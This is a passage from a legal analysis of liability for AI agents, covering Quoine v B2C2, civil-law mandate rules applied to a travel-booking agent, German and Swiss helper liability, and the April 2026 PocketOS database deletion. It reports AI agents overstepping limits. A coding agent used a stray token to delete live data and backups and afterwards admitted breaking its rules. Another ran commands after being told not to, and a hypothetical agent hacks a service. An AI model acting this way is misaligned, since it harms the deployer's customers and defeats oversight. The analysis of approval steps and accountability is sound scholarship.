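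The hardest automated-contract case so far, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), concerns a price that nobody would have agreed to in person. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, and the supply of orders on the exchange dried up.

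B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the market was empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On April 19, Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

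Four of the five judges held that the contracts were binding and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, which can release one side from a contract if the other side knew of its mistake. The majority said both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that his main aim was to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

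Judge Jonathan Mance, dissenting, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have set the trades aside because B2C2 would otherwise keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as the result of an error. He noted that a court could refuse to set the trades aside if the software had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

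IMDA's group considers it unsettled whether the majority's approach applies to today's AI agents, which are generally not deterministic. An AI agent may offer a price that no programmer or user ever considered, so the programmer's state of mind may reveal little. The group also worries that Mance's approach would make contracts less certain, because their validity would depend on what a court later considered commercially reasonable. Still, his test looks easier to apply to AI agents, because the court can compare the price with market prices without finding out why the software chose it.

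The majority's approach also affects monitoring. The Singapore Court of Appeal said that knowledge gained after programming counts if someone learns of the mistake before the contract is made and lets the software run to profit from it. A trader who is watching may have to give up a windfall that one who is asleep can keep, although deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. A rule of imputed knowledge could remove the advantage of not watching. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so its systems had access to the market price even when nobody was watching.

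Quoine might have avoided the dispute if it had had a clear right to cancel trades. A risk statement on its website said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but all five judges agreed that this statement was not part of the contracts. Under the agreement that did apply, completed orders were "irreversible".

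## What would the civil-law mandate require?

The civil-law rules on mandate cover what to do when an instruction no longer suits the situation. The EU Directive requires a commercial agent to follow reasonable instructions but does not cover that case. A mandate is a contract about a task and its limits, and the law sets out when the mandatary, who carries out the task, must ask the mandator before going further.

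Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI agent to book its employees' travel. The travel manager has told it to spend no more than €180 a night on hotels. One evening a hotel cancels an engineer's room, and the only room left in town costs €210. A human mandatary would have to decide whether to ask the manager, how long to wait, and what to do if nobody answered.

### The task and the power

Article 1984 of the French Civil Code defines mandate as an act by which one person gives another the power to do something for the mandator and in the mandator's name. The definition dates from the original Code of 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces. According to the translation in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1984 of the French Civil Code*, a mandate is either special, for one or more particular matters, or general, for all the mandator's affairs. A mandate in general terms covers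 only acts of administration, so the mandator must expressly authorise a sale, a mortgage or any other act of ownership.

This distinction suits AI agents with broad instructions. If the engineering firm told its AI agent to "take care of travel", the agent could book rooms and change trains, but it would need separate permission to sell the company car. Art. 396 of the Swiss Code of Obligations has a more specific list of acts for which a mandatary needs special authority, including settling a dispute, agreeing to arbitration, selling or mortgaging land, and making gifts. If the hotel that cancelled the room offers the firm €100 to drop its complaint, accepting would be a settlement, so the AI agent should pass the offer to a person.

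Under article 1989 of Legifrance's *Code civil* (2020), a French mandatary may do nothing beyond the mandate, and the power to settle a dispute does not include the power to submit it to arbitration. Under article 1998, the mandator must honour commitments that the mandatary makes within the power given, but commitments beyond that power bind the mandator only if the mandator ratifies them, expressly or tacitly. By analogy, the engineering firm would have to pay for a €170 room even if the manager disliked the hotel. It could in principle refuse to pay for the €210 room, unless the hotel could rely on apparent authority, which French law also recognises. But if the manager let the engineer sleep there, the firm would probably have ratified the booking.

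The mandatary must carry out the task and owes damages for failing to do so. As Bargue explains in *Droit des contrats spéciaux*, a French university course, courts presume that the mandatary was at fault if the mandate named a specific act and the mandatary did not perform it. The only excuse is *force majeure*, roughly an unavoidable outside event. If the mandate was for general management, the mandator must prove bad management.

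This matters if the vendor runs the booking service and is the firm's mandatary. If the vendor agreed to book a room in Lille for June 3 and there was none, it would have to explain why. If it agreed to "manage travel", it could argue that a single missing room was not bad management. The firm therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to give precise instructions.

### When to ask before departing from an instruction

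Section 665 of the German Civil Code covers the €210 room. It lets a mandatary depart from an instruction if the circumstances justify assuming that the mandator would approve. But the mandatary must first notify the mandator and wait for a decision, "unless postponement entails danger" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). So if the hotel will hold the room until morning, the mandatary has to ask and wait, even if the travel manager would probably accept the extra €30. The mandatary can book without waiting if the engineer is standing in the street at midnight and someone else is about to take the last room.

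In the strict German sense, a mandate is unpaid, which would exclude most business relationships. But § 675 extends most of the rules on mandate, including the one on instructions, to paid contracts for managing another person's affairs.

The Swiss rule places more emphasis on asking for permission. Under art. 397 of the Code of Obligations, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), a mandatary may deviate from instructions only if circumstances prevent it from obtaining permission and it can safely assume that the mandator would have agreed. If it deviates otherwise and the mandator suffers a loss, it has performed the mandate only if it accepts liability for that loss. A mandatary who booked the €210 room without trying to reach the manager might have to pay the extra €30.

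The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a non-binding set of model rules for European private law that legal experts drew up between 2005 and 2009, has the most detailed rules. Part D of Book IV, on mandate, calls the mandator's decisions about the task "directions". The mandatary must follow them, but must warn the mandator if a direction would make the task much slower or more expensive than agreed, conflict with its purpose, or otherwise harm the mandator. For example, if the manager tells the mandatary to use a hotel 40 kilometres away that costs €20 less, but the taxi would cost €90, the mandatary must point this out. If the manager does not promptly withdraw the direction, it counts as a change to the contract.

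A mandatary must also ask for a direction after learning something that requires the mandator to make a decision, even if no instruction forbids the next step. Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent may not have broken any instruction when it agreed to the Davos sponsorship, but the price required a decision from him, so a human mandatary would have had to ask him first.

German law and the Draft differ on what happens if the mandator doesn't reply. § 665 has no exception for silence, so the mandatary must keep waiting until delay becomes dangerous. Under the Draft, if the mandator doesn't give a needed direction, the mandatary may act on the preferences the mandator could reasonably be expected to have.

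The Draft's rule is fair to a lawyer whose client ignores every call, but the German rule is safer for software, because an AI agent that guesses wrongly about its deployer's preferences may repeat the mistake in every booking it makes. Under § 665, a mandatary in the position of the Singapore group's AI agent, which bypassed an approval step, could have released the software change without waiting for approval only if waiting was dangerous and the company would have approved.

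### A procedure for an AI agent

The table applies these rules to the travel example. Where they conflict, it uses the more cautious one.

| Situation | What the AI agent should do | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable room costs €170 | Book it and record the booking | French art. 1998: the mandator must honour acts within the power given |
| The only room costs €210, and the hotel will hold it until morning | Ask the travel manager and wait | German § 665 |
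| The manager has not replied, but the hotel is still holding the room | Contact a second person and keep waiting | German § 665 |
| Someone is about to take the €210 room, the engineer has nowhere to sleep, and nobody replies | Book it, at a refundable rate if possible, and report it immediately | German § 665, Swiss art. 397 |
| The only room costs €900, and nobody replies | Do not book it; keep trying to reach someone | Swiss art. 397: the mandatary cannot safely assume approval |
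| The manager chooses a cheaper hotel that needs an expensive taxi | Warn the manager, then follow the instruction if it stands | Draft Common Frame of Reference, IV.D.–4:101 |
| The first hotel offers €100 to settle the firm's complaint | Pass the offer to a person | Swiss art. 396 |

The hardest step for software is judging what the mandator would approve. An AI agent may predict the manager's answer wrongly, or fail to notice that it is departing from an instruction. The firm should replace as much of this judgement as it can with numerical limits. It could allow up to €250 in an emergency if nobody replies within 20 minutes, and have the booking system reject anything higher.

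The firm can use past requests to adjust these numbers. If the manager has approved 48 of the last 50 requests for rooms costing between €180 and €200, the firm can raise the normal limit to €200, which would leave the manager fewer requests to answer.

### Reports, money and conflicts of interest

Under § 666 of the German Civil Code, a mandatary must provide the necessary reports without being asked, answer questions about the state of the work, and render accounts when the work is finished. An AI agent would need a different function for each duty. A travel-booking agent, for example, could alert the manager when it cannot find a room within the price limit, show which bookings are still open, and produce a record of each completed trip.

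The Draft requires the final account to cover how the mandatary performed the task as well as the money it spent and received. For an AI agent, the record should therefore include the instruction it relied on, any approval it received, and the price. The firm should compare the record with the hotel's invoice and the card statement.

A mandatary must also hand over what it receives. Under article 1993 of the French Civil Code, this includes money the other side did not owe the mandator. If the hotel refunds the cancelled room twice by mistake, the mandatary must pass both payments to the firm, which can then sort out the error with the hotel. When the agent is software, refunds, vouchers and loyalty points may end up in the vendor's account, so the firm's contract with the vendor should require the vendor to pass them on.

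Bargue adds that a French mandatary may not, without the mandator's permission, become the other party to the deal or represent both sides. The Draft has similar rules. A vendor could easily end up representing both sides if it runs both the engineering firm's booking agent and the hotel's pricing agent, which might then negotiate with each other on the vendor's servers. The firm should ask the vendor about this before signing, because individual bookings would probably not reveal it.

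### Passing the task to someone else

An AI agent may delegate part of its work to another company's software, such as a hotel search service. Mandate law treats substitutes in several ways. Under § 664 of the German Civil Code, a mandatary may not by default transfer the task. If the mandator has allowed a transfer, the mandatary is liable only for fault in making it, such as choosing an obviously unsuitable person. § 675 extends some mandate rules to paid work, but not this one.

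French law makes the mandatary liable for a substitute if it had no power to appoint one. It is also liable if it had that power, the mandator named no particular substitute, and it chose someone notoriously incapable or insolvent. Article 1994 always lets the mandator sue the substitute directly. The Draft is more permissive. It allows the mandatary to subcontract without consent unless the contract requires personal performance, but the subcontractor must be competent, and the mandatary remains responsible for the result.

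The German default seems the best starting point for an AI agent that handles personal data, because passing on a booking may disclose an engineer's passport number. The firm could then approve services by name, and its contract could make the vendor liable if the software uses any other. A direct claim against the second company, like the one in French law, would also help, because the firm normally has no contract with that company.

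### Ending the mandate

A French mandator can revoke a mandate at will. Bargue explains that the mandator need not give reasons or pay compensation, but can be liable for damages if the revocation is abusively abrupt. However, the mandator normally has to pay compensation for ending a mandate in which both sides have an interest, such as a commercial agent's. In Germany, too, the mandator can revoke at any time.

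Article 2004 lets a French mandator demand the return of the document that proves the mandatary's power. The equivalent for an AI agent is cancelling its credentials. Under article 2005, a revocation announced only to the mandatary has no effect on third parties who deal with the mandatary without knowing of it. The firm should therefore also tell the hotels that it has revoked the agent's power.

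Under article 2006, a French mandator who appoints a new mandatary for the same matter revokes the first mandate from the day the first mandatary learns of the appointment. Installing new software does not stop the old software, so the firm must switch the old software off separately.

### What the deployer and the vendor would have to provide

During the task, the Draft also requires the mandator to answer requests for information that the mandatary needs, and to give directions when the contract requires them or the mandatary properly asks for them. A deployer that followed this rule would have to write clear instructions, name someone to answer requests, and withdraw the AI agent's powers promptly when something goes wrong. If the AI agent works around the clock and the travel manager works eight hours a day, nobody can answer its requests for the other 16 hours. The firm would need a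 second contact or have to stop the AI agent from taking on new work overnight.

Other parts of the procedure depend on the vendor. The software must be able to pause a booking while it waits for an answer, and its request should state the instruction, the proposed departure from it and the deadline for a reply. The deployer also needs a log that the AI agent cannot edit, control over which outside services the agent may use, and a switch that stops every copy, including those still waiting for an answer. A small firm usually cannot add these features itself, but it can test for them before buying. For example, it could tell the agent to find a €50 room in a city where the cheapest costs €90, and see whether it asks.

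The contract between deployer and vendor could then divide losses as the law of mandate does. Under terms modeled on the Swiss rule, the vendor would bear the loss if its software departed from a recorded instruction without asking, and the deployer would bear it if the software asked in time and nobody answered. Vendors are likely to resist the first term, especially if the deployer's instructions are vague.

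Under the Draft, a mandator who ratifies an unauthorised contract releases the mandatary from liability to it for exceeding the mandate, unless the mandator promptly says that it reserves its remedies. If the firm keeps the €210 room but wants the vendor to pay the difference, it should therefore tell the vendor straight away that it reserves its remedies.

### The "digital mandate"

Software cannot be a mandatary under current law, because it is not a person and cannot accept a mandate. The acceptance requirement is otherwise easy to meet. In France, acceptance may be tacit, for instance when the mandatary starts work, and the Draft even covers a person who acts with authorisation but never undertook to act.

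A "digital mandate" could solve this problem if a legislature gave software the capacity to accept a mandate. Gunther Teubner's proposal of partial legal capacity points in this direction. The legislature would also have to decide who pays when the software breaches its duties.

The alternative is a digital record that the deployer signs and the AI agent presents to others. The record would state the task, the spending limit, the expiry date and the acts that need approval. The software would not be a party to anything, so the law on legal status could stay as it is. Before accepting a booking, a hotel's system could check the record much as a buyer's lawyer reads a seller's power of attorney. This version looks more useful to a business, but it would limit the AI agent only if hotels checked the record.

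### Physical acts and harm to strangers

A French mandate concerns legal acts, such as making a contract or giving notice. Bargue explains that a contract for purely physical work is not a mandate, even though article 1984 speaks broadly of doing "something" for the mandator. It is usually a contract for services, or an employment contract if the worker is subordinate. If a contract covers both kinds of work, its main obligation decides the category. An AI agent that books hotel rooms therefore does the kind of work that a French mandatary does, while one that controls a building's heating does not. The wider German definition covers "work or services". Whatever the legal category, a deployer can apply the duty to ask before deviating from instructions to either kind of AI agent.

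The law of mandate protects outsiders who suffer harm much less. The Draft's rules on mandate govern only the relationship between the mandator and the mandatary. In France, mandators were traditionally liable for their mandataries' wrongs against the other party to a contract, but the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, changed this for fraud on October 29, 2021. A victim of the mandatary's fraud can still have the contract annulled, but to get damages from the mandator, the victim must prove that the mandator was personally at fault. According to Bargue, a draft reform of French contract law would restore the mandator's liability.

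Suppose a car dealer's AI agent tells a florist that a used van has never been in an accident, although the dealer's records show a serious crash. The van breaks down, and the florist loses €3,000 in orders. If a court applied the 2021 rule by analogy and treated the false statement as fraud, the florist could return the van and get the price back. But to recover the €3,000, the florist would have to show that the dealer itself was at fault, for example because it had ignored earlier complaints about false answers.

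The shopkeeper whose stock was ruined by the burst pipe never made a contract with the property manager, so the shopkeeper could not even ask a court to annul one. A claim would have to rest on the manager's own fault or on the rules that make a business liable for its helpers.

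## Can a deployer answer for software as for a human helper?

Suppose the property manager whose AI agent turned off the heating works in Germany. The burst pipe has damaged the building and ruined the stock of the shopkeeper next door. The building's owner pays the manager under a contract to look after it, but the shopkeeper has no contract with the manager. If a human caretaker had turned off the heating, a German court would start by asking whether the manager had used the caretaker as a helper and which victim was claiming, not which of the four categories the caretaker belonged to.

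### Helpers in contract and in tort

The owner would rely on § 278 of the German Civil Code, which makes a business answer for the fault of anyone it uses to perform its contractual duties as if the fault were its own. The manager promised to look after the building, so the caretaker's carelessness counts as the manager's. It is no defence that the manager chose the caretaker well and checked on him every week.

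The shopkeeper would rely on § 831, which covers harm that a helper unlawfully causes to an outsider but gives the manager a defence. In the translation in *DE BGB*, a principal is not liable if it "exercises reasonable care when selecting the person deployed" and, where the job requires it, when providing equipment and managing the work. Bezzenberger (2005) explains in *831-Schema* that the law presumes that the principal failed to select, equip or supervise the helper carefully, and that this failure led to the harm. The principal can avoid liability by disproving either presumption.

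According to *Vicarious Liability* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, § 831 of the German Civil Code reflects the nineteenth-century principle that people should be liable only for their own fault. Germany therefore never adopted the English rule that an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs however careful it was.

German courts have sometimes stretched contract law so that victims don't have to rely on the weaker claim under § 831. In a 1911 case summarised in University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a customer was looking at linoleum when the shop assistant pulled two rolls aside, and they fell on her and her child. She never bought the linoleum, but the court held the shop liable under § 278 because the two sides already owed each other care while preparing a sale. It thought leaving her with only § 831 would be unjust.

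The *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911), which contains the Swiss Code of Obligations, has a similar pair of rules.

| Rule | Who can claim | What the helper must have done | Does careful supervision excuse the business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German § 278 | The other party to the contract | Fallen short of the care the business owed | No |
| Swiss art. 101 | The other party to the contract | Caused damage in a way that would be blameworthy if the business had done it | No, but the contract can limit or exclude liability in advance |
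| German § 831 | An outsider | Caused harm unlawfully while doing the task, even without fault | Yes, if the business proves it |
| Swiss art. 55 | An outsider | Caused damage while doing the work | Yes, if the business proves that it took all due care |

Under § 278, the contract between the business and its helper is irrelevant, so the helper can be an employee, a subcontractor or a relative who helps out. Section 831 is narrower because the helper must follow the business's instructions, so a court may still have to ask how much control the business had.

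### Staff or equipment?

Both German rules refer to a "person", so neither covers software directly. In *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), an article on attributing an AI system's conduct and knowledge to its user, the law professor Philipp Hacker argues that courts could apply both by analogy. He imagines a company that cleans flats with a robot. One customer has a table with a tree-shaped stand. The robot mistakes it for a real tree further away, bumps into it and breaks a vase worth €500. Nobody could have foreseen that particular mistake.

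If a human cleaner had knocked over the table, the company would have to pay under § 278. If the cleaner's well-maintained vacuum had exploded and broken the vase, the customer would normally have to claim from the manufacturer. The robot does the work of both, so a court has to choose between the two rules.

Hacker's choice depends on the kind of risk that caused the damage. The business should bear the "personnel risk" that a helper makes a bad decision of its own. The "product risk" that equipment is defective belongs mainly to the manufacturer. The more autonomous the software, the more its mistakes resemble those of staff.

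Hacker distinguishes three degrees of autonomy. Weakly autonomous software needs constant guidance and checking, so its human overseer is the helper, and the business answers under § 278 for the overseer's mistakes but not for the software's. Fully autonomous software needs no on-the-spot supervision and adapts to new situations in ways that nobody programmed in detail, so § 278 applies to what it does. For software in between, § 278 applies if people step in only occasionally, but not if they must correct the software in many critical situations, as they might during a trial run.

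A robot that follows a fixed program is merely automated, even if nobody watches it. If a fully autonomous robot explodes because of bad soldering, the manufacturer should be liable, because the robot's decisions played no part in it.

Hacker would hold the cleaning company liable partly because the customer chose to deal with it. A customer who had to sue a distant manufacturer instead might face higher legal costs and a greater risk that the defendant could not pay. The company can also control the robot better than the customer can, for example by auditing it regularly. Hacker does not rely on the common argument that whoever profits from a helper should bear the losses, because customers may profit too, through lower prices.

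His scheme requires courts to settle technical facts. Konertz and Schönhof complained in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht* (2020) that some legal writing described AI imprecisely or overestimated it. The second complaint is weaker now that AI agents handle longer tasks, but a court would still need to know how a system works and how often staff correct it.

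Oddly, the scheme could also give customers a weaker claim when a person supervises the AI agent than when it works alone. Suppose a clerk must approve every refund that a shop's AI agent proposes. If the clerk approves them without reading, the clerk is careless and the shop has to pay. But if the AI agent misreports a document that even a careful clerk would not have checked, the customer may have no claim under § 278.

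### Did the legislature leave a gap?

A German or Swiss court can extend a rule by analogy only if the legislature left an unintended gap and the new case resembles those the rule covers. *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (Lohmann and Preßler, 2021) compares § 278 and art. 101 and argues that both conditions are met.

In a leading Swiss commentary, Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand object that the legislature knew about machines but made businesses answer only for persons, so it must have left machines out on purpose. But they accept that there may be a gap for robots and self-learning algorithms, which the legislature could not have considered, so the objection hardly affects AI agents. Lohmann and Preßler reject it even for older machines, because they find no evidence in the history of art. 101 that the legislature ever considered whether a machine could be a helper.

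For Germany, they find the gap by comparing § 278 with § 831. Without § 278, the manager would be liable to the building's owner only for choosing, instructing or monitoring the AI agent badly. The manager's promise to look after the building would become a promise only to organise the work carefully. The legislature accepted that result in § 831 for people outside a contract, but rejected it between contracting parties.

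Lohmann and Preßler liken software to human helpers because both involve a "delegation risk", which a customer faces when a business brings in someone the customer did not choose and cannot assess or control. This risk comes from the decision to delegate, whether a person or a machine does the work, so their argument does not depend on Hacker's degrees of autonomy. They propose amending both codes so that the rules on helpers also apply when a business performs a contract through a "technical application", a term broad enough to include simple machines.

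This approach is easier on customers, who seldom know how often a company's staff correct its software. But courts must still decide whether a business has delegated a task to a machine or its staff have merely used the machine to do it.

### Teubner's partial legal capacity

Some German scholars object that treating software as a helper would in effect give it legal capacity, which only the legislature may grant. Lohmann and Preßler reply that a court can treat software like a helper when applying one rule without giving it any rights or duties. German courts have already gone further for some human groups. For example, the Federal Court of Justice recognised that associations of flat owners have partial legal capacity, although no statute expressly said so.

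Gunther Teubner would openly give software partial legal capacity. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner, 2024), he and Anna Beckers treat electronic agents as representatives when they make contracts and as helpers when they perform them. They also propose a similar liability towards people outside the contract. The software would have only the capacity it needs for these roles, and the business using it would pay any damages.

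They accuse most legal writers of simple-mindedness for treating autonomous algorithms as mere tools. They argue that private law already lets software make contracts that bind a business, but that these writers disguise this as the business's own action. When the software makes a harmful decision even though everyone involved was careful, nobody is liable. They also object to giving the same software one status when it makes a contract, another when it performs the contract and a third when it injures an outsider.

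The claim that nobody is liable is slightly overstated, because a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product without being at fault. But Hacker also doubts that product liability covers these cases, since it is unclear when an AI system's bad decision counts as a defect.

Partial legal capacity is more useful for software that makes contracts than for software that performs them. As Lohmann and Preßler explain, a representative makes legally binding declarations, while a helper only has to carry out a task, such as cleaning a flat. They add that analogy is more practical for helpers because a local court could adopt it in its first AI case. They would expect the Federal Court of Justice to decide on partial legal capacity, which Swiss law has not adopted.

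### Can software be at fault?

Under § 278, a business is liable for its helper's fault. When the helper is software, this raises the same problem as in US vicarious liability, because there is no wrongdoer. Software selects the action that scores highest on its mathematical function. It cannot get distracted or knowingly choose a worse option, so critics say it makes no sense to blame it for failing to do better.

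Hacker answers that nobody can prove that a careless human could have acted differently either. The law assumes so for practical reasons, and could make a similar assumption about software. He argues that the fault requirement in § 278 serves to limit liability, so any test that limits liability in a similar way can replace it. Its purpose cannot be punishment, because the business that pays may have done nothing wrong. Hacker would not drop the requirement altogether, because the business would then have to guarantee the result. He would leave that change to the legislature and would consider it, if at all, only for manufacturers.

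Lohmann and Preßler think that § 278 needs no substitute for fault. The cleaner in Hacker's example has no contract with the customer, so strictly speaking, even a human cleaner cannot be at fault for breaching one. Courts have to compare what the cleaner did with the care that the company owed, and they can do the same for a robot.

Swiss law supports their argument. The 1883 version of the rule required fault by the helper, but the current version, art. 101, mentions only the damage the helper causes. In 1921, the jurist von Tuhr expected courts to treat the missing fault requirement as a drafting error and return to the old rule. The courts asked whether the helper's act would have been blameworthy if the business had done it. Lohmann and Preßler find even that question outdated because it suits a farrier whose assistant shoes a horse, but not a town whose hospital employs surgeons to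 transplant hearts. They would ask directly whether the work met the standard the customer could expect under the contract.

Their answer is more persuasive than Hacker's comparison with human free will, because it relies on what courts must already do with human helpers. It is still contested in Germany. Hacker cites a Düsseldorf appeal court decision, published in 1995, holding that a business does not answer under § 278 for a helper who is incapable of fault.

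The objection has much less force under § 831, where the prevailing view requires only that the helper caused the harm unlawfully.

### A careful person or a comparable system?

Hacker would measure software against a careful human in the same situation, much as Huberman proposes for common-law countries. A careful cleaner would not have knocked over a clearly visible table, so the company must pay for the vase. In a second example, the robot brushes against and tears a flat's "wall" made of thin foil that looks exactly like plastered stone. A careful cleaner would have been fooled too, so the company owes nothing.

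The alternative is to judge the AI agent by the technical standards for systems of its kind. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's AI agent pays €8,400 on an invoice for €4,800. The firm is liable under the human standard, because a careful bookkeeper would have read the figure correctly. It might escape liability under the technical standard if every comparable system sometimes misreads invoices in this way. Now suppose the agent pays a forged invoice that would have fooled any bookkeeper, although most comparable systems would have recognised the fraudster's account number. The firm is then liable under the technical standard but might escape liability under the human one.

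The technical standard gives businesses more reason to use software that avoids mistakes people cannot avoid. Under the human standard, a company gains no protection from liability by buying a robot that can recognise foil. Hacker acknowledges this but expects the company to buy it anyway, to avoid disputes and attract customers. He rejects the technical standard mainly because, in 2018, he could find no agreed standards for training such systems. Any that emerged would also be addressed mainly to manufacturers, so he thinks they belong in product liability.

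Lohmann and Preßler also start with the human standard. If a care-home resident falls because a care robot left her alone for a moment, the home is liable only if proper care required constant supervision. But they think courts will need a "digital" standard once software does a job in a fundamentally different way from people, or does jobs people never did. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast for such a standard. Beckers and Teubner call their own standard for harm to outsiders the "reasonable algorithm".

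For most office work today, the human standard seems more workable, because a judge can find out how a careful bookkeeper handles an invoice.

### What the deployer would have to prove

Hacker would also apply § 831 to sufficiently autonomous software. The software follows instructions in the sense the rule requires, because the business decides when, where and for what purpose it works and can withdraw it at any time. But he expects most businesses to escape liability, because it would normally be enough that the business or the manufacturer had regularly tested that type of system under real conditions and that someone had responded properly to known errors. The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more often they would have to test.

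*Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (Mayrhofer, 2023) divides the special duties under § 831 into selection, supervision and instruction. To defend itself against the shopkeeper, the property manager would therefore need dated test results, the instructions in force on the night of the frost, and a record of earlier faults and what it did about them. If it had supervised the AI agent well but kept no records, it might be unable to prove its defence.

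If a court refused to apply § 831 by analogy, the shopkeeper could still sue the manager for its own carelessness under § 823, the general rule on torts. The manager's duties would be much the same, but the shopkeeper would in principle have to prove that the manager had breached them. The analogy therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof to the business that has the logs.

None of these records would excuse the manager in a claim by the building's owner under § 278, because good supervision is not a defence. German contract law presumes that a party who breached a contract was at fault, so the manager would have to show that a careful caretaker would also have turned off the heating that night, perhaps because every forecast predicted mild weather.

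Art. 101 of the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* allows the parties to limit liability for helpers in advance, so a Swiss manager could try to negotiate such a clause with the owner instead of supervising the software more closely. The clause would not bind the shopkeeper, who has not signed it.

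## What would each category make of the same incident?

The German and Swiss rules on helpers protect a business's customers better than they protect people who have no contract with it. Much depends on that contract in a real incident from April 2026, because the businesses that suffered most were the deployer's own customers.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small US company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X on April 25, 2026. The day before, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine job in a test copy of PocketOS's system. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for another and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file.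 It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

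Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the rest, which it had done by April 27. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. The rental firms therefore lost mainly a weekend to disruption and emergency work, not three months of bookings.

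The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds of access, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A court would want to know who is right, because PocketOS would look more careless if it had passed over a safer token.

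When Crane asked the AI agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed and broken its safety rules. This answer is weak evidence of the cause, since IMDA warns that such explanations may not accurately represent how the system reached its decision. The rule it quoted covered only "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A human programmer would have understood the rule's purpose, but PocketOS would have been safer with a rule against deleting anything without approval.

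### Who would answer to the rental firms?

The category of the AI agent makes little difference to the rental firms' most obvious claim, which is against PocketOS for breach of contract. PocketOS promised them the service, and it would still be bound by that promise if it gave the work to someone or something else. The subscription terms would determine whether PocketOS had promised that the data would be available or only that it would take reasonable care, and whether its liability was capped.

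PocketOS might also be liable for its own carelessness under any of the categories. In his defence, Crane says he used the best model available and gave it explicit safety rules. Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, sees the incident as a lesson about governance and controls. A court might accept that PocketOS could not have known how much the token allowed. The lack of a recent backup elsewhere is harder to excuse, because Railway stated in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that "wiping a volume deletes all backups."

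#### As an employee

A human programmer who deleted the volume to repair a test system would have been doing the job carelessly, so PocketOS could be vicariously liable even though its rules forbade the deletion. Huberman's version of the test leads to the same result for an AI agent, because a reasonable programmer would have checked what was on the volume. The questions in *Acting with AI* give a less certain answer. The deletion was a step towards a goal a person had set, but the AI agent used access nobody had meant to give it and did not ask before doing something irreversible. A court could treat those last two facts as a reason to hold the developer responsible.

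English law can hold a business liable without treating software as an employee. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a business is generally not vicariously liable for an AI tool, but can be for an employee who uses one negligently. If a PocketOS programmer had carelessly left the token where the AI agent could read it, the claim could rest on the programmer's mistake. But the rental firms' losses were purely financial, and courts often leave such losses to be dealt with under the contract.

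An employer in PocketOS's position would have tested the AI agent where it could not reach live data and checked its record. Crane lists earlier failures by Cursor, including one in December 2025 in which an AI agent ran more commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." He cites these failures as evidence against Cursor's maker, but a rental firm's lawyer could also cite them against PocketOS, as warnings it should have found.

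Preventing the deletion would have required a step where someone had to approve it before it ran. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the AI agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it, so closer monitoring would not have been enough.

#### As an independent contractor

Cursor's maker supplied a product that PocketOS ran on its own projects, so it resembles the seller of a crane more than a contractor. Railway fits the contractor category better because it stored the data on its own systems and decided how deletions worked. If Railway's carelessness caused the loss, the contractor rule would normally protect PocketOS from tort claims by outsiders, but the rental firms could still sue PocketOS for breach of contract.

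They might also sue Railway or Cursor's maker directly, but they probably have no contract with either. IMDA's group discussed a similar problem in a hypothetical case. A woman tells her AI agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the AI agent hacks into it and exposes other customers' data. The group was unsure whether the AI agent's supplier had a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty of care.

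A careful client would have read Railway's terms, kept a copy of the data with another provider, and negotiated a deadline for recovery and compensation if it was missed. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* also discusses the incident as a contract risk.

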